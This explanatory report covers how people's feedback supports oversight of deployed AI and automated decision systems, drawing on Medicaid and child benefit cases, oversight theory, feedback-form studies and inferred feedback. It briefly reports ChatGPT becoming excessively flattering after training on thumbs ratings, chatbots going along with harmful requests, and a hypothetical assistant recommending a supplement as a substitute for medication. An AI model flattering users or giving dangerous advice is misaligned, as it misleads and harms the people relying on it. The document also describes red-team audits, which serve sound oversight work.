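# Collecting Human Feedback to Oversee Deployed AI Systems

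## What feedback on AI decisions is and how it serves oversight

Feedback on AI decisions is information from people about what a deployed AI system gets right or wrong. Explicit feedback is a judgement someone gives on purpose, such as a rating, a comment or a report. Implicit feedback is a judgement the system's operator infers from behaviour, such as when a person rephrases a question after a chatbot answers it poorly. Companies collect both to improve their products. Feedback also serves human oversight, in which people monitor an AI system and can correct, stop or change what it does. These people can check only a fraction of what a busy system produces. They also often lack a fact that would expose a mistake, and someone outside the organisation may well know it.

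### One refusal, from decision to reply

In August 2025 Marie Noon, a former bank manager in Michigan with a rare inflammatory disease, applied for Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. She qualified through Freedom to Work, which covers disabled adults who work. *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled*, by KFF Health News, reports that Bridges, the eligibility software that the consulting firm Deloitte runs for the state, did not register Noon as disabled. Medicaid is supposed to count only half the earnings of some disabled applicants. The state counted all of hers and decided that she earned too much.

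The notice, which arrived in September, cited incorrect income information and wrongly stated that Noon was not disabled, but it gave her something specific to dispute. Some automated systems give no reasons with their answers. One is BOSCO, the software that decides who gets a subsidy for electricity bills in Spain, according to Civio (2025), the transparency group that successfully sued the Spanish government for the program's source code.

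Noon gave feedback first by phone and then through appeals, which are formal requests to reconsider a decision. She said the state workers she reached by phone "didn't know anything about" Freedom to Work. When a complaint arrives, the organisation should record it with the decision it concerns and triage it, which means working out how urgent it is and whether it points to a mistake in one file or a fault that affects many. Checking for a wider fault matters more with software than with clerks. In the BOSCO case, Spain's Supreme Court spoke of a "multiplier effect", because an error in the program could deny thousands of people what an official's mistake would deny to one.

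The state approved Noon's coverage in January 2026. By then she had paid hundreds of dollars for her medicines and cut back on doctor's visits. The state has given no other reply, and Anastassia Kolosova, the disability rights attorney who helped her, has not managed to get a meeting with officials about what went wrong. Kolosova's organisation hears of perhaps two or three Freedom to Work refusals a month. Michigan's health department says it knows of no systemic problem with disability cases, and Deloitte says it found no anomaly causing routine denials. A few calls a month to one advocacy group can't establish whether the problem is systemic, but checking how many refused Freedom to Work applications had proof of disability on file probably could.

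A complaint about a different problem in Bridges led to a change. In September 2024 a lobbyist for Michigan's mental health providers wrote to the department that disabled people were ending up in Plan First, a limited programme for family planning and sexual health. The state sent Deloitte a change request, and since January 2025 Bridges has had to evaluate every other kind of coverage before it can approve Plan First. The department says it made changes to "address concerns raised by advocates", not to correct system errors. It had denied any problem with Plan First until KFF Health News produced the lobbyist's email.

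HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, went through the same steps on a much larger scale. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, traces them almost week by week. In 2025 the Home Office matched child benefit records against airline data to find claimants who seemed to have left the country. HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 of them while it asked for proof of residence. The airline data had known gaps: it included cancelled trips, and it missed people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home across the land border. During a pilot, experienced staff had first searched payroll records for signs that claimants still worked in the UK, but HMRC dropped that check for the rollout.

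HMRC handled 132 calls from claimants about the scheme in the week of 15 September, 1,131 in the week of 29 September and 3,205 in the week of 27 October. It saw the need to act around the middle of October but did not stop opening new enquiries until the end of the month. In the weeks beginning 13 and 20 October, it opened 9,839 enquiries, about two in five of the total. Complaints about child benefit as a whole did not increase, so a manager watching only those figures would have seen no sign of a problem.

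HMRC corrected both the individual decisions and the process behind them. It brought back a simplified payroll check, through which it reinstated 5,327 payments by mid-November, and let people confirm their residence by phone. It eventually found 59% of the suspended claims eligible, compared with 46% in the pilot. Part of the rise may come from the phone option, which required less evidence. HMRC told Parliament that it had apologised and backdated the payments, but it could not tell the auditors how long reinstatement took on average.

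Neither scheme is a prime example of modern AI, and HMRC maintains that its staff, not software, decided each suspension. But a person disputing a refusal takes the same steps whether or not the system uses AI. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), covers both kinds of system and treats the problems of supervising them together.

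### What users, affected persons and reviewers can see

Noon was an affected person, someone about whom an AI system makes or shapes a decision, whether or not they use the system. Affected persons know their own circumstances, as Noon knew that she was disabled and a British parent knew that the family had cancelled its trip. But they cannot see how the system reached its result or what happened in anyone else's case. Noon could not have told a typing error in her file from a fault affecting every Freedom to Work applicant.

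A user operates an AI system or talks to it. Users know what they were trying to get done, which a chat transcript captures only in part. But they often ask about subjects they know nothing about, where they are badly placed to notice a wrong answer. Companies still rely on them for part of the oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how chatbot providers advise users to check important answers, and how AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf, stop to ask users for approval. Some users do this well without being asked. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the record of a 2025 research seminar, includes a talk by Motahhare Eslami of Carnegie Mellon University on users who investigate and document algorithmic harms themselves. Eslami said these users often uncover harms that formal audits miss, especially harms to marginalised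 communities.

Reviewers are the people an organisation assigns to check a system's decisions or outputs. They see both the file and the output, and over months they can compare many cases. They can also look for missing information. GovExec (2026) quoted Sandra Flint, a senior official at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), telling lawmakers that when data seems to be absent from the agency's automated claims tool, the decision-maker can go out and find it. Staff may be free to do this, but it is less clear how often they have the time. VA employees told Hogan (2026), in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, that an automated claims tool makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. Reviewers also tend not to learn how a refusal affected someone after the file closed, unless that person writes in.

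A person can belong to more than one group. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool, overrides individual outputs and reports the pattern of errors to the people responsible for the tool.

### In the loop and on the loop

AI developers also use the word "feedback" for the preferences they collect before release, when they pay people to compare a model's answers and then train the model on their choices. These labellers judge samples that the developer picked, no decision about anybody depends on a single comparison, and nobody is waiting for a reply. Feedback on a deployed system concerns an output that has reached a real person or is about to, and that person usually wants a different outcome first. A company may later train on its users' ratings, but that doesn't help the user who got the bad answer.

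The phrase "human in the loop" blurs this difference. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, note that computer scientists use it for both an annotator who labels training examples for a learning system and a manager who can override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. They propose a causal test for systems in operation, which amounts to asking what happens if the person does nothing. If the system produces no decision, the person is in the loop, like a gate. If the system produces a decision anyway but the person could have prevented, modified or overridden it, the person is on the loop, like a switch.

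An older scale of automation levels shows how easily human approval can turn into a human veto. At one level the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves, and at the next it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. On the scale, this is only a small increase in the machine's authority, but for Baum and Laux the human now has a different kind of role.

People on the loop can act in real time or later. Review is real-time if they can step in before the output takes effect, even if the review is slow. For example, an official who checks a week's refusals in one batch before anybody posts the letters is doing real-time review. Later review uses logs and periodic audits, and it changes how the system behaves in future. Baum and Laux add a third mode, in which people set limits on the system in advance and revise them as they see how it behaves. The EDPS regards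 the real-time stage as potentially the most consequential because it is the last chance to prevent harm.

Most feedback from affected people comes too late for that. Noon could not dispute a refusal before it was made. But the timing is partly a design choice. In its second rollout, in March 2026, HMRC began giving claimants a month to prove their eligibility before any suspension, so they could object while they still had the money.

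Appeals fit the scheme awkwardly. Later review, as Baum and Laux define it, affects only future decisions, whereas an appeal reopens one already made. In a talk that Langer and colleagues summarise, Anne Lauber-Rönsberg of TU Dresden lists examination after a challenge separately from both approval and monitoring, which seems the better way to classify appeals.

### Why routine approval is not oversight

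Baum and Laux argue that requiring an official to sign off on every decision of an unreliable system does not by itself provide oversight. They define an overseer as someone systematically prepared and positioned to monitor a process and to intervene so as to substantially reduce the risks that the AI creates. An official whose click the system needs to continue is a component of the process. If the official approves every case regardless of what the file contains, the results are the same as they would be without an official. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) applies the same reasoning to people who supervise AI agents on less critical tasks.

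Some of this is true by definition, because Baum and Laux define oversight as something done from on the loop. A conscientious official who reads every file and refuses to sign the bad ones surely oversees something, and Baum and Laux can accept that. On their account, such an official holds two roles at once, and the duty to keep the process running can compromise the critical distance needed to check it. That duty also invites automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They propose an independent overseer at a higher level and interfaces that make disagreement visible.

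Some cases support this worry, though they don't show how common the problem is. The EDPS cites police in Durham, England, who in 2017 began using a tool that sorted suspects by risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. The child benefit scheme is arguably another example. HMRC says no payment stopped without a member of staff acting, but about 14,000 claimants lost their payments and were later found eligible by HMRC.

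Noon and the British parents were not part of the process, so what they reported did not depend on how alert an official was that day. They were still not overseers in the sense used by Gaube and colleagues, who treat oversight as deliberate work that an organisation assigns to particular people. Feedback is one of those people's sources of information. Gaube and colleagues mention a hospital compliance officer who orders a model to be retrained in response to patient reports.

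### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access (knowing enough about the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. They derive these conditions from philosophical accounts of moral responsibility and from the aim of reducing risk, and no experiment establishes them. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, with the required level depending on the setting.

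Feedback contributes most to epistemic access. An overseer must know what the system is doing, whether a risk is present and which action would reduce it. Noon's disability and the cancelled flights were facts an overseer needed, and HMRC's staff could no longer find some of these facts themselves once the payroll check was gone. Sterz and colleagues say an overseer needs enough knowledge for the task, not perfect knowledge. The quality of the notice also matters here, because a person who gets no reasons can report that the result is wrong but not where the error lies.

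Causal power means being able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. A complaint form that nobody reads is another. The EDPS notes that when the English exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied it, so more feedback would not have helped the group. Feedback adds causal power only where a rule attaches a consequence to it, as when an appeal obliges someone with authority to reopen the case.

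Feedback could either strengthen or weaken overseers' self-control, which Sterz and colleagues use to mean the ability to decide on a course of action and follow through. This requires overseers to keep their attention on the job. Most people can't do that while watching an uneventful system all day, and reports that direct them to particular cases should make it easier. Three thousand calls a week may make it harder, since Sterz and colleagues also list exhaustion among the things that undermine oversight.

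Overseers also have to want to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who is supposed to prevent unfairness and also to invite only the best candidates, two duties that can conflict. HMRC had a similar problem. Its indicators for the child benefit scheme counted non-compliant claims and losses prevented but did not directly measure what claimants went through, and an internal audit found that the team had concentrated on fraud to the detriment of claimants. Managers learned about the effects on claimants from parents' calls. Whether feedback changes what staff are willing to do also depends on how much effort it takes to act on it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report each time they override the system may leave some wrong outputs uncorrected.

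## How users are asked for feedback

Users, like overseers, probably report fewer errors when reporting takes effort. Chatbot users usually report a bad answer by clicking an icon beside it, which opens a small form. The form may have preset categories, a box for comments, a privacy notice and a message confirming that the feedback went through. Affected persons often have no such form, and Marie Noon had none when Michigan refused her Medicaid.

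Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) studied these forms with the online marketplace eBay in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*. They began with 40 popular products that had generative AI features. In March 2025, eight of these, including Tripadvisor's AI and Yelp's assistant, had no dedicated way to give feedback on the AI. The researchers documented how the other 32 collected feedback. Then 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, each rated three products from a selection of the 32 on 11 criteria, such as how easily a user could find where to start. Finally, 13 eBay users in the US tried a prototype form in one-hour video calls. They each imagined a problem with an eBay feature, such as a biased or inaccurate answer, and showed how they would report it.

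eBay funded the research and employs two of the four authors, though the other two planned, ran and analysed the user tests. Thirteen people can reveal how users misread a form, but not how many users would misread it.

### Finding the button

Frik and colleagues found that people have trouble finding a feedback icon when they must hover over the answer, press and hold it, or open a menu. All 13 participants noticed thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons placed below an answer. They took longer to notice icons above it because they read down the page. Some missed icons placed on top of a generated image.

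Where a platform puts its report option can change how many people use it. *Nudging users to report potentially harmful online content* (2023) describes a randomised trial by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, in which adults browsed six clips, three of them potentially harmful, on a mock video platform. Only 2% of participants reported anything when the report option was behind a three-dot menu, compared with 6% when there was a visible flag. When the platform also prompted people who had just disliked or commented on a clip, 22% reported something, and the reports didn't become less accurate.

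Ofcom cautions that people may report more when they know they are in an experiment, and that prompts may lose their effect with repetition. The trial also concerned videos, not AI answers. But a chatbot user who has just clicked thumbs-down has shown displeasure in much the same way, so a well-timed follow-up question would probably help with chatbots too.

### Thumbs, stars and flags

A thumbs-down takes one click, which matters because few users rate answers. It records that the user was unhappy, but not why. Participants in the eBay study readily used it for unhelpful or irrelevant answers.

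Participants mostly disliked the alternatives to simple thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. One said five stars offered "too many shades of gray", and it was unclear what the stars applied to. Some were unsure how a flag next to the thumbs differed from a thumbs-down. A text link without thumbs was less noticeable and did not allow a quick vote. Frik and colleagues recommend thumbs with a bold label such as "Share feedback", plus a separate option for reporting a problem.

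A vote measures approval, and people can approve of a bad answer. Frik and colleagues recount OpenAI's 2025 report that an update to its GPT-4o model had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. One cause OpenAI identified was a new training signal based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-up from someone who enjoyed the flattery is sincere, but it's poor evidence that the answer was right.

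A thumbs up or down may make clear whether a user is pleased, but not what the user is judging. *Feedback + Control*, a chapter of Google's guide for designers of AI products, describes thumbs up and down as unambiguous. But even when an eBay feature had produced a single item, participants disagreed about whether the vote applied to that item or to the whole feature. Answers that combined text with product listings were more confusing. Some people thought the thumbs covered only the listings, while others thought they covered the listings and the text, or the entire feature.

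Frik and colleagues suggest testing separate thumbs for each part of an answer, which could make it clearer what a user is rating. The eBay evaluators worried that users would mix up the thumbs, and that complaining about the whole feature would take more work. A label that names the thing under review, such as "Share feedback on image", takes less effort and may be enough for simple features.

A thread on OpenAI's forum, *I’m confused about the thumbs up/down in regards to the following message*, shows how an unclear request for feedback can confuse users. ChatGPT had displayed a warning that some content might violate OpenAI's policies, and invited users who disagreed to give the response a thumbs-down. One user was happy with the answer and thought the warning was mistaken, but feared that a thumbs-down would report the answer as inappropriate. Another user explained that a separate moderation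 system had produced the warning, but this did not resolve the confusion. An engineer who saw only the vote could easily blame the wrong system.

### Categories and comments

Preset categories let a company count complaints and send them to the right team. Most of the eBay participants liked them, and some thought the categories made it more likely that somebody would act on the feedback. Most also thought eight options was a reasonable number, though several wanted "Other" at the end.

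The wording of the options caused more trouble. Existing products offered options such as "Being lazy" and "overactive refusal", which developers understand but shoppers may not. Evaluators also struggled to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate". Most participants either didn't know they could choose several options in the prototype or assumed they couldn't. Google recommends mutually exclusive options in most cases. This looks like a mistake for problem reports, because an answer can be both inaccurate and dangerous, and users could then report only one of those problems.

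Legal categories are even harder for users to apply. Participants in the eBay study doubted that they could judge whether something broke copyright or privacy law. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could help users choose a legal category. They gave 450 people in Germany a mock social media feed with two illegal posts in it, and a reporting form modelled on Facebook's. One group got no help. For a second group, an AI assistant suggested one category from German law and gave a reason. A third group saw AI-written arguments for and against several categories. The researchers deliberately made the AI wrong about one of the two posts.

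When the AI was wrong, 46% of users who saw a single suggestion chose the right category, compared with 74% of those who saw competing arguments. When it was right, the figures were 87% and 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither kind of help improved users' written reasons for their reports. So if a company adds an AI assistant to its complaint form, the assistant's mistakes can end up in the complaints. It may be better to ask users what happened and let a reviewer pick the legal label.

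Comments let users describe what happened, including facts that no designer thought to list, but they take effort to write and somebody has to read them. Small details of the form affect what people write. In the eBay prototype, the label "Do you have any other feedback? (Optional)" led some participants to think the box was only for problems missing from the list above. A few found a box two or three lines tall less inviting, as if the company expected a short answer. Several thought the best report would combine a category, for sorting, with a comment, for detail.

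Frik and colleagues advise making both optional, because a user who feels obliged to explain may leave without voting. They also advise against asking for screenshots unless the team needs them. Participants understood why a screenshot would be useful, but many said they probably wouldn't provide one, and some assumed that eBay could already see the whole session.

### Why serious harms go under-reported

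Every product with preset categories covered ordinary quality problems such as relevance, accuracy and tone. Only some covered bias, danger or offensive content, and some put those options on a second level of the menu. Frik and colleagues point out that users who see no such option may not realise the company wants to hear about these problems. Users might also file a dangerous answer under "inaccurate", where it would look like any other factual error.

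Some companies put serious complaints on a separate "Report" path. One reason to do so is that several eBay participants who imagined a serious harm skipped the thumbs, which they saw as just a vote. They looked in menus or for customer support instead, and some wanted to tell the chatbot itself. But a user who starts with the thumbs may never find the other path, and the paths for legal complaints usually had more steps and text. Frik and colleagues recommend offering harm categories both in the thumbs feedback and on the "Report" path.

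ChatGPT users can report content in the app or through a web form. According to OpenAI, a user in the app clicks thumbs-down, "Select an issue", and "Safety or Legal concern", then follows further prompts. OpenAI's web form, *Report Content*, is for potential policy violations and illegal material, and the company asks for links to the content. MLex's *ChatGPT's reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns* covers field research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which concluded that ChatGPT falls short of baseline expectations for reporting.

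Users may file fewer complaints when the form is hard to find, as a German case from before the chatbot era suggests. A 2017 law required large social networks to publish how many complaints they received about illegal posts. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2019), Facebook's first report listed 886 complaints, while Google counted 215,000 for YouTube and Twitter counted 265,000. Google and Twitter had built the legal complaint into their normal reporting tools, but Facebook users had to find a separate form in the Help Center. Germany's Federal Office of Justice called that form "too hidden" and fined Facebook €2 million for an incomplete report. Facebook said it would appeal.

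The three platforms differ in other ways, so the form may not explain the whole gap. Many of the missing complaints had also reached Facebook. The Federal Office of Justice found that most users complained through the ordinary channel, which Facebook left out of its count. Harm can therefore be under-reported even when users complain, if the company files their complaints where nobody investigating serious harm will look.

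Adding a harm category doesn't help much if users misread it. In the prototype, participants took "Unsafe" to mean physical danger and rarely thought of harassment. Those who chose "Stereotyping or bias" also chose "Offensive or inappropriate". Frik and colleagues therefore recommend merging the three options into two, "Offensive or biased" and "Inappropriate or harmful". The merged options are easier for users, but a team looking for discrimination would have to read the comments to separate it from rudeness. Frik and colleagues also suggest that companies remove options that users rarely choose, except for the harm categories, because a rare report of harm may still be important.

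### Privacy notices and confirmations

When a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years, and removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback. The full conversation is useful to investigators, but a user who clicked on the last answer may not have meant to share what came earlier.

Most of the products that Frik and colleagues examined gave no indication of what happens to feedback or who sees it. When there was a notice, it usually appeared only after the user clicked to vote, and sometimes after the vote had already been sent. Many of the 13 participants expected eBay to receive the AI's answer and the exchange that led to it. Only two mentioned that eBay might also collect information they had not typed, such as their location or purchase history.

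Most participants weren't very concerned about anonymity, however. Some saw an advantage in attaching their user ID, because eBay could then ask follow-up questions. Anonymity involves a trade-off for oversight, because a company that can't link a report to a person may be unable to warn someone who is about to act on dangerous advice.

Users need to know that their feedback arrived. Every participant understood a filled-in thumb to mean that it had, but some products gave no sign, and users usually could not look up what they had sent. Google encourages designers to go beyond a thank-you and tell users what will change and when, for example that their next recommended run won't include hills. Frik and colleagues recommend that companies thank users and say that they take feedback seriously, without promising a personal reply. That is sensible for complaints about tone, but someone who reports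 a dangerous answer should probably also get a reference number so that they can ask later what was done about it.

### Users who go looking for failures

Feedback forms depend on users running into problems during ordinary use. In organised audits, people deliberately try to make a system fail and document the results. Twitter invited the public in 2021 to look for bias in its image-cropping algorithm. At an event at the DEF CON hacker convention, more than 2,000 people attacked chatbots from several companies. Researchers have also built tools for such audits. One, WeAudit, guides users through exploring a system, inspecting its outputs, reflecting on possible harms and writing a report, which other users can discuss and verify.

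Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, added AI helpers to a process based on WeAudit. Co-author Motahhare Eslami has argued that users often find harms that formal audits miss. The team recruited 71 students from a single US university course, most of whom had never done this kind of testing. Each student tried to make an AI shopping assistant fail, spending 12 minutes with the AI helpers and 12 minutes without them, in an order that varied between students. One helper suggested messages to send, another flagged possible failures in the replies, and a third drafted the report.

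With AI help, the students' average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2% of attempts, though 35 of the 71 students found nothing in either round. The AI mainly broadened the range of approaches each student tried, since the group as a whole had covered every approach and every type of failure without help. Several students said the AI's suggestions had influenced the messages they later wrote themselves, which could make a crowd of auditors less varied over time.

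It is hard to say how much of the rise was real, because the students themselves decided whether an attempt had succeeded, and when they had AI help they saw the AI's opinion first. The AI flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges. Students recorded the same type of failure as the AI in 264 of those, even though they counted only 51 attempts as successful. They also submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. The median report grew from 16 words to 52, but one student admitted spending little time thinking about the reports when the AI was helping. This looks a lot like automation bias, and it undermines the purpose of asking users, which is to get a judgement the AI can't supply. Independent experts could settle the question by rating the same conversations without knowing which had involved AI help.

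Park and colleagues then interviewed four people who evaluate AI systems in e-commerce and showed them the students' reports. The evaluators disagreed on what to look at first. One would escalate privacy and fairness problems even if they were rare, another started with the most severe failures, and a third started with the largest category and asked whether the model or a missing moderation layer was at fault.

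In the interviews, practitioners wanted to know what the auditors had tested, including attempts that found nothing, and how they reached each finding. They also wanted to replay successful attacks after a fix to see whether they still worked, and to check the AI helpers, for instance whether the attacks they suggested were up to date. A complaint form rarely collects enough information to do any of this.

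### One harmful answer, reported twice

Park and colleagues give the example of a shopper whose mother can't afford her medication, so the shopper asks which supplements could manage her blood sugar instead. Suppose the assistant recommends a herbal product as a substitute, the mother stops taking her tablets and falls ill, and the shopper returns to report the answer.

If the shopper can only click thumbs-down, the company receives one negative vote. An investigator has to find that vote among all the votes about prices and delivery times. If the conversation was stored and the investigator can open it, they will probably see the danger, but the conversation doesn't show that anyone fell ill. If the company kept only the vote, the investigator can do little more than count it.

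A structured form could collect much more than a thumbs-down. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 forms for reporting flaws in AI systems and consulted 49 experts before building their own. Their form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the user answers yes to the last question, the form gives guidance on where to report instead, because possessing the evidence can be illegal. The other answers determine which questions come next. The example below compares the thumbs-down with a possible version of this form for the shopping assistant, with the eBay study's categories added.

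| What the investigator needs to know | Bare thumbs-down | Structured form |
|---|---|---|
| What was wrong | A guess from the conversation, if the company stored it | "Inaccurate" and "Inappropriate or harmful", with a comment that the mother stopped her tablets |
| How urgent it is | No information | "Yes" to whether harm has already happened |
| How to reproduce it | Only what the company's own logs contain | The question, the model version, the app or website, and the country |
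| Whom to contact | Nobody, if the company has removed the user ID | The shopper, if they left contact details |

With the second report, the investigator can ask the same version of the model the same question, then vary the illness and the wording to find out how far the problem extends. They can search for other customers who got similar advice, warn the shopper that the product doesn't replace the medicine, and repeat the test after a fix. They would still need to check why the mother fell ill, because they have only one person's account.

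A user who reports a problem is unlikely to know the model version, so the company should fill it in automatically. Longpre and colleagues found that most existing reporting forms record only the model's name or leave other details to an open text box, although developers also need the version, how the model was accessed and the location. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. People who file reports wanted a simple form, while those who receive them wanted detail. The FLARE-AI form is meant to satisfy both, with six required fields and up to 30 in all. Security researchers tried early prototypes, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

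Few shoppers would look for a form with 30 fields, let alone fill it in. After each thumbs-down, a company could instead ask whether the AI's answer could hurt someone, and show the longer form only to shoppers who say yes.

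## How feedback is inferred from user behaviour

A follow-up question after a thumbs-down reaches only the users who click, and very few do. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied a coding assistant that Google provides to its own developers. Over nine weeks, a random sample of 372 developers sent it about 36,000 messages but rated about 200 of its answers, or 0.6%. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, found only 65 clicks on the dislike button in 40,000 sessions with a popular Chinese AI assistant.

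Companies look for implicit feedback in what users do after getting an answer. It is much more plentiful than ratings but harder to interpret. Someone who rephrases a question may be unhappy with the answer or may just have thought of a better question.

### Sentiment in the next message

Nam and colleagues assumed that a developer's next instruction often reveals what they thought of the last answer. They excluded the first message of each conversation, since there was no earlier answer to react to, which left about 29,900 messages. They then used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to classify each message into one of five categories, from extremely negative to extremely positive.

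Developers often paste error messages into the chat, and the model tended to misclassify these as anger. Whenever it classed a message as negative, the researchers used a second prompt to separate the developer's own words from the pasted text, then reclassified only those words. They then converted the categories to scores from -1 to 1 and averaged them for each conversation.

About 7% of all messages were classified as negative and 1% as positive. The combined 8% is more than 13 times the share of messages with a thumbs rating.

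To check the labels, two of the researchers read 50 messages from each category in context and judged whether the developer was satisfied. The software's labels matched their judgments 75% of the time overall, and 85% of the time on negative messages. But the sample had equal numbers from each category, whereas about nine in ten of the scored messages were neutral, so the 75% figure is not a reliable estimate of accuracy on ordinary traffic.

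Sentiment scores tended to agree with thumbs ratings, but only 32 turns had both a rating and a positive or negative score. For most of the 200 or so rated answers, then, the developer's next message was neutral or there was no next message. Sentiment analysis would have missed those opinions, which is a good reason to keep collecting thumbs ratings.

Tone can also miss serious criticism, because people can point out a serious mistake politely. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a project that simulates users of coding agents, instead looks for "pushback", which covers correcting the agent, interrupting it or changing course because of what it did. A calm question about a case the agent's code doesn't handle counts as a correction.

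With coding agents, a company can also check whether people keep the code. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 6,000 sessions in which developers kept only 44% of agent-written code in the version they finally saved to the project. Some of the rest may have been correct but dropped because the plan changed.

### Repeats, rephrasings and skims

Hong and colleagues, most of whom work at the technology company Tencent, searched the 40,000 sessions for six signs of dissatisfaction.

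| Signal | How the software detects it | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | The next message closely matches the previous question | 10,337 |
| Rephrasing | The next message rewords the previous question | 4,773 |
| Skim | The user replies too soon to have read the answer | 756 |
| Complaint | The next message matches a fixed pattern of dissatisfied wording | 199 |
| Dismissal | The next message matches a fixed pattern of dissatisfied wording | 187 |
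| Explicit dislike | The user clicks the dislike button | 65 |

A reply counts as a skim if it arrives within 30 seconds and within 0.15 seconds per character of the answer. The per-character limit matters only for answers shorter than 200 characters. Answers in the benchmark averaged around 800 characters, so a skim is usually just a reply within 30 seconds.

The researchers derived their rules from what users did around the time they clicked dislike, and set the skim thresholds using skims that came before a dislike. A language model then checked the matches. The rules therefore reflect real displeasure, but only that of the very few people who click the button. Others may show displeasure differently or just leave.

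Repeats and rephrasings make up 93% of the signals, so the totals depend heavily on whether those are really complaints. Three people with customer service experience tried to tell good cases from bad ones without seeing the labels derived from users' feedback. They were right 66% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The labels capture something people can recognise, but a reviewer who relied on a single label would often be wrong.

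### Learning from conversation logs

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) examined when users comment on answers during a conversation. They labelled every user message after the first in about 100 conversations from two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat. LMSYS users were mainly comparing chatbots, while WildChat users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations.

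Liu and colleagues found feedback in the user's second message in 43 of 74 LMSYS conversations and 30 of 34 WildChat ones. From the fifth message on, 109 of 111 contained feedback. Praise was rare. These shares are far higher than Google's 8%, probably because the researchers counted any sign that an answer fell short, including a polite request to label the axis of a chart. Their software caught only 36% of the feedback they had marked by hand.

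They then tested whether complaints could improve a model. A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote new answers to replace those that had drawn negative feedback, either after seeing the complaint or from scratch. Then they trained two small models on the new answers.

With WildChat data, training on answers that used the complaint led to better scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, but worse scores on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests. One model scored 31.8 on WildBench after training on these answers, compared with 51.7 after training on answers written from scratch.

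Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow them less closely. Another possible reason is that many complaints are personal. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. They had a model sort real complaints, and it classified only 47.9% as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. Praise can also mislead, as Liu and colleagues found users praising chatbots for going along with harmful requests.

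Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the feedback is better than such results imply, and blame the AI judges that score the answers. In their tests on real conversations, the larger of two models fixed the problem in 89% of cases when given the user's complaint and 70% without it. For the smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%. Yet when only the answer written with the complaint fixed the problem, an AI judge often failed to prefer it. For the larger model, the judge preferred that answer just 34% of the time.

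The researchers also used an AI model to judge whether answers had been fixed, and on real conversations its judgments agreed only weakly with a person's. It checked whether the new answer did what the user asked, not whether the user was right. The evidence is stronger for errors the researchers planted, because they knew the correct fix. The larger model repaired 86% of these answers with no feedback, 90% when told only that something was wrong and 96% when told how to fix it.

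In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results without sorting the feedback. They calculated how likely a model was to produce each word of an answer, first without the user's next message and then with it. Training made the model less likely to use words that became less probable once it had seen that message. For example, if a user asked for a plain yes or no and complained about getting a sentence, training would penalise the extra words.

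After training on 14,000 WildChat conversations, the model Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. A smaller model improved on some tests but got worse at hard maths and coding questions. Training on logs can therefore make a model somewhat better on average, but an overseer still can't tell from these gains which past answers were wrong or who acted on them.

### Mouse and eye movements

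Users can reveal a preference without typing anything. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid online workers as they questioned chatbots, and estimated from webcams where the workers were looking. In about half of the 1,336 tasks, the workers chose between two answers shown side by side.

A model given only the text correctly predicted which answer people preferred 55% of the time, little better than chance. Adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. People tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and to read further into it. Mouse data helped more than gaze data overall, perhaps because people have to move the mouse to scroll through a long answer. Gaze data was more useful for short answers.

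The 64% is probably too high. The researchers picked the 50 most useful measurements using all of their data, including the choices they later tested the model on. When they kept every measurement, accuracy was 61%. The workers also had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic and rate the answers, which ordinary users don't. The researchers deliberately offered topics that people had heard of but didn't know well, so a preferred answer was not necessarily a correct one.

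### When satisfaction and correctness come apart

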